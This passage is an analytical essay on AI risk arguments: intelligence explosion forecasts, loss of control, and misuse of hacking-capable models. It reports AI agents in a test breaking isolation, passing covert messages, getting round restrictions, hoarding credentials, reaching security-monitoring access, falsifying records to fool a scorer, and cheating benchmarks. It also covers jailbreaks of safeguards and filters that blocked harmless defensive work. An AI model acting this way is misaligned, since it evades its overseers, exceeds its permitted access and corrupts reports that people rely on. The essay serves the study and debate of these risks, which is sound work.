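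Company researchers may know more, or they may be more inclined to believe in what they are building, and the interviews can't settle which. The sample also leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, found some of them by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", and asked early participants to suggest others. Twenty out of 25 is therefore a poor guide to opinion across the field. The interviews are more useful as a record of what insiders expected. Four interviewees proposed tracking the length of task AI can handle, from one or two hours at the time to research projects of 40 hours or more. A year later, METR's figure for public models was up to 27 hours, though this was measured on tests rather than real projects.

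Such figures persuade some people and not others because people make different assumptions about how AI research works. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, experts disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off, and their views went with their assumptions. CSET concluded that new data might not be enough to resolve the dispute, and that it might be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

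People can read OpenAI's November figures accurately and still disagree about what they imply. Someone who thinks the slowest step limits research will notice the 75 per cent failure rate on inference code, and expect people to remain the bottleneck there however good agents become at watching training runs. Someone who thinks AI labour can replace most other inputs will notice that the overall success rate doubled in seven months.

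CSET was only partly right, though. The autumn's evidence changed Patel's view considerably and made it much harder to argue that nothing had accelerated. The remaining disagreement is also smaller than the tone of the argument suggests. In a November conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that either figure was high enough to require a plan.

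CSET still wanted better data, and complained that the public depended on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. METR's access to Anthropic was an improvement, but Anthropic decided what METR could publish. Outsiders may see even less in future. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems best at research for their own use.

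## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: the argument about loss of control

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack it, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice. The incident raises the question of whether people can control the AI systems they already have, and that question doesn't depend on whether AI is speeding up its own development.

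### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI intended each agent, a running copy of a model with its own task, to work alone and without internet access.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had first found ways to leave one another messages in May, during training. Late that month an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alarm about the messages on 27 June, but staff on call decided that the test could continue. In early July the agents' traffic crashed an internal service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed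 on 7 July. Within a day the agents were communicating again.

They entered Hugging Face's systems on Saturday 11 July and spread over the weekend. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), still not knowing whose AI was responsible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July. Investigators connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July.

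The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and taken full control of at least one. They obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models and datasets its users download. The agents also used four accounts belonging to other people on four outside services. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

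OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had driven the attack (OpenAI, 2026). It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. If the most serious kind of alert goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

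In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. But developers would have to report only certain serious events that happen outside structured testing, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report this incident.

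### How many agents took part

Different accounts mention a single AI agent, two models, 700 agents, 1,200 agents and "thousands". Most of these figures are compatible because they count different things. A developer can run any number of agents on one model at once.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most careful count in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying its records and took no payment.

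| What the figure counts | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Models involved | 2 | OpenAI |
| Agents launched on the test | At least tens of thousands | Wijk and colleagues |
| Agents that used the main message board | About 1,200 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Messages and files they exchanged | More than 70,000 | Wijk and colleagues |
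| Actions in Hugging Face's log of the attack | More than 17,000 | Hugging Face |

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) gives the figure of "thousands", but it also reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, so "thousands" is probably a loose description of the same 1,200 agents. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's internal research model, and about 5 per cent ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

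These counts are more reliable than any account of the agents' reasoning. A single agent's record often ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators used AI agents to read the records. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found mistakes in their work and couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

### The argument in four premises

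The argument that people could lose control of AI has four premises:

1. AI systems act on goals, in the sense that they choose steps towards a result and look for other steps when the first ones fail.
2. These goals can differ from what developers and users intended.
3. The systems have enough ability and access for the difference to matter.
4. People fail to correct the systems in time.

If all four premises are true, people lose control, at least for a while. None of them involves AI that improves AI. A company that stopped all research could still lose control of a model it already had if it gave the model enough access.

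Even a harmless goal can give a system a reason to seek control. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Both could get what they want if everything were a red cube, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they become rivals for it. The reasoning is strongest for a system that pursues its goal without limit and weaker for one that does a task and stops.

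The July agents did not stop easily, and some kept going for days. No OpenAI model had correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. Those 198 were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were collecting credentials and access because these might be useful to the group.

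Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI had written in July that they broke in to get the answers to the test, but the agents could already produce the answer to any task within hours of finding one another. They had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had got their answers. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the answers they already had would have earned full marks.

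The incident fits the second premise well. The instructions told each agent to use one specified weakness in its target program, and agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways round it. Some noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but went ahead anyway. OpenAI thinks its training may have contributed, because models in one training run were rewarded after getting round their restrictions.

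A sceptic can reply that the break-in was unsurprising, because OpenAI had told its models to break into software and had removed the safeguards. The company's later tests partly support this. With the software and instructions that ChatGPT normally uses, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. But companies run a great many agents. If one agent in 50 misbehaved without these protections and one in 5,000 with them, a company running a million protected agents would still have 200 that misbehaved.

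The third premise doesn't require superintelligence. The July agents overwrote one another's work and spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. They were dangerous because there were hundreds of them and they shared what they found. The investigators think the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done, even over a long run.

Riemer and Peter were right that the model learned nothing from the break-in, but the group of agents did learn from it. One agent passed its notes to another that had more time left, and agents that found the message board after 13 July adopted a method that earlier agents had left there. A group of agents can therefore become more capable without anyone retraining them, though this isn't recursive self-improvement, since it produced no better model.

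On the fourth premise, correction failed several times before it worked. The managers who dealt with the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, although others in the company had seen agents using it in May. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning but wasn't using it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The attack also ended partly by chance. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators think some outside process probably shut them down.

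### Control lost for days and then regained

Once people knew about the agents, they could stop them. Hugging Face shut them out about two days after they got in, and OpenAI began ending the test runs on the day of its alert. The incident was therefore not a loss of control by the Institute for Security and Technology's strict definition. It is a borderline case under the looser definition, which is that people can't readily correct or stop a system. OpenAI couldn't correct the agents' attack on Hugging Face for more than a week, but only because it didn't know about it. OpenAI writes of models approaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control", which suggests it doesn't think the models involved in July had reached that level.

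A lasting loss of control would require agents to keep running where their operators couldn't find them or switch them off. In July, most of the agents' activity depended on computers that OpenAI controlled. The most worrying step towards a lasting loss of control came on 19 July, when the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The secrets they read inside the company included credentials from its security monitoring tool. Agents with that kind of access might be able to interfere with the systems meant to catch them, though OpenAI attributes everything these agents did to attempts to complete the tests.

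The incident is also poor evidence of how common such behaviour is. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded that question, as well as how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI, but nobody can calculate a rate from a few disclosures.

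### What speed adds

AI agents can act quickly, and developers can quickly replace one generation of models with a better one. An intelligence explosion is mainly about how quickly models improve, but the speed at which agents act already makes faults harder to catch.

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 11 July, hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours of a breakthrough. Defenders can partly keep up by using AI. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI, and its own agents then worked through the attack log in hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work, so it had to switch to an open-weight model on its own computers.

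The faster AI progresses, the more a delay matters. About six weeks passed between the first warning at OpenAI and the break-in. If research ran ten times faster, those six weeks would bring more than a year of progress at the current pace, and the fault might by then be in a much more capable model. Similarly, a company that needs six months to understand a fault and train it out will have the fix ready for the next generation if it produces one a year. If it produces one every two months, three more generations will arrive before the fix does, and each may have new faults.

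Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the world would by default have no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error". In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander describes the extreme case, a sudden takeoff in which researchers would have to work out how to align the AI before they had anything to experiment on. In a slow takeoff they wouldn't need to get everything right in advance, though the result would depend on companies and governments competing in their usual disorderly way. The sudden scenario also assumes that conventional wisdom still puts transformative AI thirty years away, which is hard to reconcile with the forecasts of 2026.

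Speed makes correction more likely to fail, but correction can fail even when there is time to act. OpenAI had six weeks to act on what its own staff had seen. More time would have helped only if the warning had reached someone who understood it and could stop the tests.

### Whether Yudkowsky and Soares need an explosion

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute conclude that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, a much stronger claim than the four premises support. They argue that superintelligence will come eventually, and that developers can't choose its goals because they train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece. They also argue that nearly any goal would give such a system a reason to take power, and that humanity would get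 only one chance to prevent it. The book calls for a global halt to large-scale AI development.

In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on a fast takeoff but devotes very little space to defending it. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, an alignment researcher accepts that Yudkowsky thinks an intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely, and that his institute has discussed one since it was called the Singularity Institute. But the researcher argues that the AI systems in the book's disaster scenario can't improve themselves much, and become vastly superintelligent only well after humanity has lost power. According to the researcher, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the scenario that way to show that their main argument doesn't need an explosion.

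The researcher seems to be right about this. The reply reproduces Peter Wildeford's summary of the book, which mentions self-improvement only as one of several advantages machines have over brains. None of the summary's steps requires rapid progress, but they do require AI that can defeat humanity. Someone who expects progress to stop short of that can therefore reject the book and still accept the four premises. For the same reason, the July incident is much better evidence for the four premises than for near-certain extinction.

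Collier also objects to the claim that humanity gets only one chance. She argues that people will have more than one if progress is continuous. The researcher responds by comparing the problem to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have only just noticed. Past experience of spaceflight would help, but humanity would still get only one attempt, because failure would kill everyone. Similarly, developers might learn from a weak AI system that tried to take over and failed, but they still wouldn't have dealt with one that could succeed.

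The comparison is sound, but it is partly true by definition, since nobody can try again after a fatal failure. The important question is how far lessons from weaker systems carry over. The researcher thinks it is hard to say whether the first truly dangerous system will resemble today's models.

Gradual progress might also make a takeover harder, because a new system would face people who had had years to prepare and other AI systems nearly as capable as itself. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that thousands of AI systems might wait and then act together. The July incident gives this some support, because agents cooperated, even across two models, although OpenAI had tried to isolate them from one another. A few refused, and some took steps to stop the transfer of private data. But while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board joined in. All the agents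 came from one company, and most ran on the same model, so this is much weaker evidence that rival companies' systems would cooperate.

### Finding and fixing faults

If there is no intelligence explosion, people might deal with AI as they have dealt with aircraft and medicines. Accidents happen, investigators find the causes, and engineers make changes. OpenAI's response to the July incident fits this pattern. Besides adding monitoring, the company is training its models to stop and report it when a task seems impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. On this view the incident was useful because it exposed serious faults while they were still fairly easy to fix.

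I think this is the best reply to anyone who thinks a single misaligned system must lead to catastrophe. But it assumes that people can still fix what goes wrong and that faults become apparent before they do irreparable harm.

Gradual disempowerment challenges the first assumption. It is a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over the work that made people necessary. Companies replace staff because AI is cheaper, and officials let AI draft decisions and later let it make them. Each step may be sensible and work as intended. But governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies could ignore its population more easily than one that relied on taxing wages. By the time most people objected, they might have little bargaining power left.

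This argument doesn't depend on misaligned AI, because every system may do exactly what its owner wants. There is also no accident to investigate. Its weak point is that a process lasting decades gives people many elections and chances to change the law, and societies have restrained profitable practices before, such as child labour. Defenders can answer that any company or country that holds back will fall behind one that doesn't, much as Vinge argued about safety rules. The strength of this pressure depends on how widely institutions adopt AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence suggests that adoption in high-stakes settings is still far from complete.

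The investigation of the incident is a small example of how such a handover might start. The investigators' AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had to take much of it on trust. They considered this a serious limitation, but they couldn't have finished in the time available otherwise. People could hand over the supervision of AI in the same way, through a series of reasonable decisions.

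The second assumption, that faults become visible, could fail if AI systems become better at deception as they become more capable. Developers can catch a clumsy system misbehaving and train the behaviour out. A more capable one might recognise a test and behave well until it could get away with something worse. The researcher who replied to Collier suggests that developers could miss the danger even if the system had no long-standing plan. A system too weak to take over has no reason to think about doing so, and such thoughts might first appear in a system strong enough to act on them. Developers would then have corrected only the faults that appeared in weaker systems.

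At least 20 per cent of the July agents whose records the investigators studied were interested in tampering with those records, and about 7 per cent falsified small parts of them. In every case the investigators saw, the agents said they aimed to fool the automated scorer, not people. The falsified entries the investigators found were obvious tests, but the investigators could have missed subtler ones. The agents didn't seem interested in disguising their written reasoning, and one suggested that it might not be logged. OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning, so they would be much less useful against agents that had learned to disguise it.

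Well-hidden deception is hard to test for, because a safe system and a deceptive one could both pass. This makes the argument difficult to refute, but a clean test result can't count as evidence for it either. Some methods depend less on how a system behaves when it knows people are watching. METR has called for independent investigations into why AI agents misbehave, and The Decoder reports that METR recommends experiments that remove part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. But each experiment requires retraining a model, and during an intelligence explosion a company might move on to a more capable model before the result arrives.

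## Restricted model releases in autumn 2026: the argument about misuse

Even if a company could rule out hidden deception in its AI systems, it would still have to decide who may use them, because an obedient system is dangerous when used by someone who wants to cause harm. In autumn 2026 the American company Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot each released a model that was very good at breaking into software. They used different methods to limit how much the models would help criminals.

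### Anthropic's two versions of one model

On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so the company lets anyone use it. Organisations have to apply to use Mythos for security work or biomedical research. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Mythos comes without those safeguards.

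Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this arrangement, which the company had introduced in June with the previous generation. When someone asked Fable 5 about certain topics, a weaker model answered instead. The company set the safeguards cautiously, knowing they would catch some harmless requests, and they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Most of those interruptions probably affected innocent people. If, for example, safeguards trigger in 4 per cent of sessions and one session in a thousand is malicious, at least 97 per cent of the interrupted sessions are harmless.

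These safeguards are meant to stop misuse by strangers who have accounts. Fable is an online service, so Anthropic can change the safeguards at any time and close the accounts of people who abuse it. A technique for getting round Fable 5's safeguards soon led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic had to withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that they returned at the start of July with a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

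A filter that fails 1 per cent of the time is poor protection by itself, because someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. But a company that runs its own service can notice the attempts and lock the person out.

Even with vetting, a dishonest employee of an approved organisation could misuse Mythos, and a thief who copied its weights could run it unmonitored. Restricting access also lets one company decide who gets some of the strongest tools for attack and defence, which can add to the concentration of power.

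The tightest restrictions did not last long either. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of this class, and allowed only a handful of organisations to use it. Less than three months later, the company released a public version. The safeguards may have improved that quickly, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason to decide that they had.

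### Moonshot's cuts to the training data

Moonshot couldn't rely on safeguards of this kind because its model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has open weights. Anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and modify it. The developer then has less ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It also can't recall the files, and users can try to train the model to stop refusing requests.

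Moonshot therefore tried to make the model itself worse at hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot found the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, although its training included these security tasks. Before the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

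It then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the AI agent received the program's source code, a short hint and a working copy of the program. It had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any instructions the attacker chooses. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

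| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. This is probably because exploiting a flaw depends heavily on understanding code, and Moonshot wanted to keep that skill. Someone with the weights could also try to train the model on the missing material.

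Moonshot defended the release by saying it aims not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. It compared K3.1 Pro with closed models that had been public for at least three months and found it still trailed them. This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the public can use models such as Fable only with their safeguards on, while a criminal whom Anthropic would turn away cares about the best model available without safeguards.

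K3.1 Pro narrowly passes that harder test against DeepSeek's model. The cuts lowered its score from above V4.1-Flash's to below it, so an attacker who already had V4.1-Flash gained little from the release. But the principle only governs who goes first. If every developer stays just behind the leader, open models will still get better at hacking as quickly as the leader does.

### What the misuse argument needs

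The argument that AI could enable serious misuse has four premises:

1. Someone intends to cause serious harm.
2. AI makes that person more likely to succeed.
3. The person can get access to the AI.
4. Defences don't make up for the extra help.

Anthropic's safeguards are meant to deny access, and Moonshot's cuts are meant to reduce the help.

None of the premises involves an AI system with goals of its own, because the attacker supplies the goal and, if necessary, the plan. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that misuse may begin with a system working as intended, and that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. A misaligned system might be a worse tool for a criminal, since it could ignore instructions or attract attention.

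The argument doesn't depend on self-improvement either. If every AI company stopped its research tomorrow, people could still use the copies of K3.1 Pro they had already downloaded. The danger might shrink as defenders caught up, but it wouldn't disappear immediately.

Solving alignment would only partly address misuse. Alignment makes misuse easier if it means that a system does what its user wants. If it means that a system refuses to help with serious harm, misuse becomes harder, but only for as long as users can't remove the refusals.

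A sceptic could attack any of the four premises. In cybersecurity it is hard to deny that people intend harm, because many criminals make a living from attacks. Far fewer people want to kill millions of strangers, and those who do may lack the patience or organisation to try. Even if all four premises are true, they support only a conclusion about serious harm, not extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step towards extinction doesn't support the whole path, because people live all over the world and some might adapt even to an enormous disaster. A test showing that a model can break into a server is therefore very weak evidence that misuse could end humanity.

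### How well the models attack

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test new models for their governments. In July they examined Kimi K3, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It gives credit for each stage toward a complete attack. The other, called The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker who already has some access to the network must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

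| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 |

Until then, the open-weight model best at hacking had been GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. K3 was better but still far behind the leading closed models.

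UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards turned off, to find out how capable they were, but the public gets these models with the safeguards on. K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards. A criminal might therefore have got more practical help from K3 than from a stronger model that refused.

An attack that succeeds once in ten attempts can still be useful to a criminal. Someone who tried the same attack against 20 similar networks would have about an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a route through it. On a real network, the first few failures might alert the defenders. The result shows that K3 can attack small, badly defended networks once it is inside, but it is much weaker evidence about well-run ones.

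Scores also depend heavily on the test. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution in a third of the tasks on Moonshot's benchmark, but in none of the 41 on ExploitBench. The two tests use different software, and Moonshot's agent gets the source code and a hint. K3.1 Pro's 81 per cent therefore doesn't mean that four out of five real attacks would succeed. The comparison between the versions with and without the cuts is more trustworthy than either score alone, because both versions' scores come from the same test.

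### GLM-5.3 and the missing wave of attacks

Open-weight models improved quickly after July. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Zhipu AI's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) without human help. The paper compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent), a difference too small to matter much.

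Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic employs the researchers and competes with Zhipu AI, so it benefits from a report that makes a rival's free model look dangerous. But CAISI had already published its own assessment, which ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity.

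According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. One might expect a wave of attacks if such a model made them much easier. Lambert thinks this finding weakens the case for banning open models.

The absence of reported harm from the model after a month is good evidence against the most alarming prediction, that disaster would follow within weeks, but weaker evidence that the model has done no harm. Investigators usually can't tell from an exploit which model helped to write it, and victims may take months to discover a break-in or never report it. Criminals also need time to learn new tools. Someone who expects a gradual rise in attacks would have predicted much the same result after a month, so the finding is barely evidence against that view.

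The models' unreliable behaviour is another reason to doubt their scores. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks, but also broke the rules in other tests and cheated to get correct answers. Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. A model that cheats may be less skilled than its scores suggest. It may also do things its user never asked for, so a criminal who uses one could be unable to control what it does.

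All these tests measure what a model can do alone, not how much it adds to what a person can do. An expert hacker might save 20 hours on a network like The Last Ones, while a novice who could never have finished it gains a new ability. To measure these gains directly, researchers would need to compare people working with and without AI.

### What defenders gain

The skills that help attackers find flaws in software also help its owners find them first. Trusted security teams in the Project Glasswing programme used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues present this as a head start on attackers, who had no comparable model at the time. Judging by GLM-5.3, the head start lasted about five months.

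Whether five months is enough depends on how quickly developers can fix a flaw once someone finds it, and how quickly everyone who uses the software installs the fix. Moonshot's benchmark consists of flaws that are already public, which are most dangerous before people install the fix. A company that updates its systems within a day can gain a great deal from AI, but a hospital running old, unmaintained software may only become easier to attack.

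Moonshot argues that open weights help with this problem because more organisations can inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. An organisation that Anthropic hasn't approved, or that can't send its code to an American company, has few other options. Hugging Face, for example, needed an open-weight model to analyse the July attack because the safeguards on commercial models didn't distinguish defenders from attackers.

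Governments face the same difficulty. In October, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, along with restrictions on AI tools that look for vulnerabilities. The ban would do defenders little harm, but the restrictions could hurt them as much as attackers unless officials can tell good buyers from bad ones.

### Why biology is harder to judge

Anthropic's safeguards also cover biology, where most of the worry is about novices. Bengio and colleagues described company tests that could not rule out meaningful help with biological weapons, which is a much weaker finding than showing that the models do help. Even if a model answers difficult biology questions very well, a person still has to obtain materials and do careful practical work.

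A direct test would be to randomly assign novices to do harmless laboratory tasks with AI or with only the internet. But the outcome people fear is rare. If one novice in 1,000 could complete a difficult project without AI and two in 1,000 could with it, AI would have doubled the danger. A trial would need about 23,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Researchers can run smaller trials on easier tasks, but they then have to guess how the results apply to harder ones. A small trial that found no effect would be only mildly reassuring.

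The drawbacks of caution are easier to see. In August, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards so that they blocked about 85 per cent fewer requests, because they had been stopping too much harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company continued to bar research with both peaceful and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology. Researchers in those fields may be developing vaccines or antidotes, so the remaining blocks can also hinder useful work. Access to Mythos is meant to reduce this problem.

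There is still a reason to be stricter in biology than in cybersecurity when the evidence is equally thin. A software company can send out a fix in days, but developing, producing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer, and many people could die in the meantime.

### A worked example

A calculation with a made-up number can show where an intelligence explosion would matter. Suppose 1,000 people are willing to attempt a large cyberattack in a given year. The expected damage for that year is the number of people multiplied by each person's chance of success and by the damage from each success.

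| Situation | Willing attackers | Chance of success for each | Damage per success | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 0.1% | $100 million | $100 million |
| AI that anyone can use freely | 1,000 | 0.5% | $100 million | $500 million |
| The same AI, with safeguards that stop four attackers in five | 1,000 | 0.18% | $100 million | $180 million |
| Much stronger AI after an explosion | 1,000 | 5% | $1 billion | $50 billion |
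| The same stronger AI, with much better defences | 1,000 | 0.5% | $1 billion | $5 billion |

With safeguards, 200 attackers get AI help and the other 800 do not, which gives an average chance of 0.18 per cent. In this example, freely available AI makes the expected damage five times as large before any intelligence explosion, and safeguards remove most of that increase.

An intelligence explosion would have little direct effect on the number of people who want to cause harm, though that number might grow if attacks began to look easy or if rapid change left more people angry and out of work. Better tools could help attackers succeed more often or help defenders stop them. The damage from each successful attack would grow most if the explosion brought entirely new weapons, as some researchers expect.

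Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying every factor in one universal formula, because this hides differences between kinds of danger. The example has this fault, since an average chance of 0.1 per cent could mean that ten experts each have a 10 per cent chance and 990 novices have none. If AI raises the experts' chance to 15 per cent, it adds half a successful attack a year. If it also gives each novice a 0.5 per cent chance, it adds about five more. Safeguards that stop only novices would then prevent most of the extra attacks, but not necessarily most of the damage, since experts may choose bigger targets.

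Expected damage is an especially poor guide to the risk from biological weapons. An attack that killed 10 million people once in a thousand years would have the same average yearly death toll as accidents that killed 10,000 people every year. Governments can learn from the accidents and reduce them, but they might get no practice before the attack.

The calculation also leaves out time. Suppose an explosion made AI progress ten times faster, and developers of open models still took five months to match the leaders. Their models would then trail by more than four years of progress at today's pace, and attackers using them would have comparatively weak tools. If open developers also automated their research and stayed as close in ability as they are now, the defenders' head start would shrink from five months to about two weeks.

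## The researchers' warning of September 2026 and the reply that an explosion may not matter

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers warned governments that automated AI research might set off an intelligence explosion. Alan Chan of GovAI, which studies AI policy, is the first author of their paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* His co-authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check on their growth models.

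Two months later, the economics writer Noah Smith asked whether it matters if there is an explosion at all.

### What the paper claims

The main claim is that years of progress could fit into months if AI takes over most or all AI research and nothing slows the feedback loop too much. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they think the productivity gains from automation haven't yet reached the level an explosion would require. They are more confident about the first step, and say outright that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years.

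They expect a large effect because automation would add so many researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or word fragments) a day. On a set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper counts as one researcher's working day. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers, with a margin of about a factor of ten either way. This assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all its computing power to run it, leaving none for customers.

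Chan and colleagues add that AI progress would slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers. This is probably true, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of having far more, because a shortage of other resources could limit what the extra researchers achieve.

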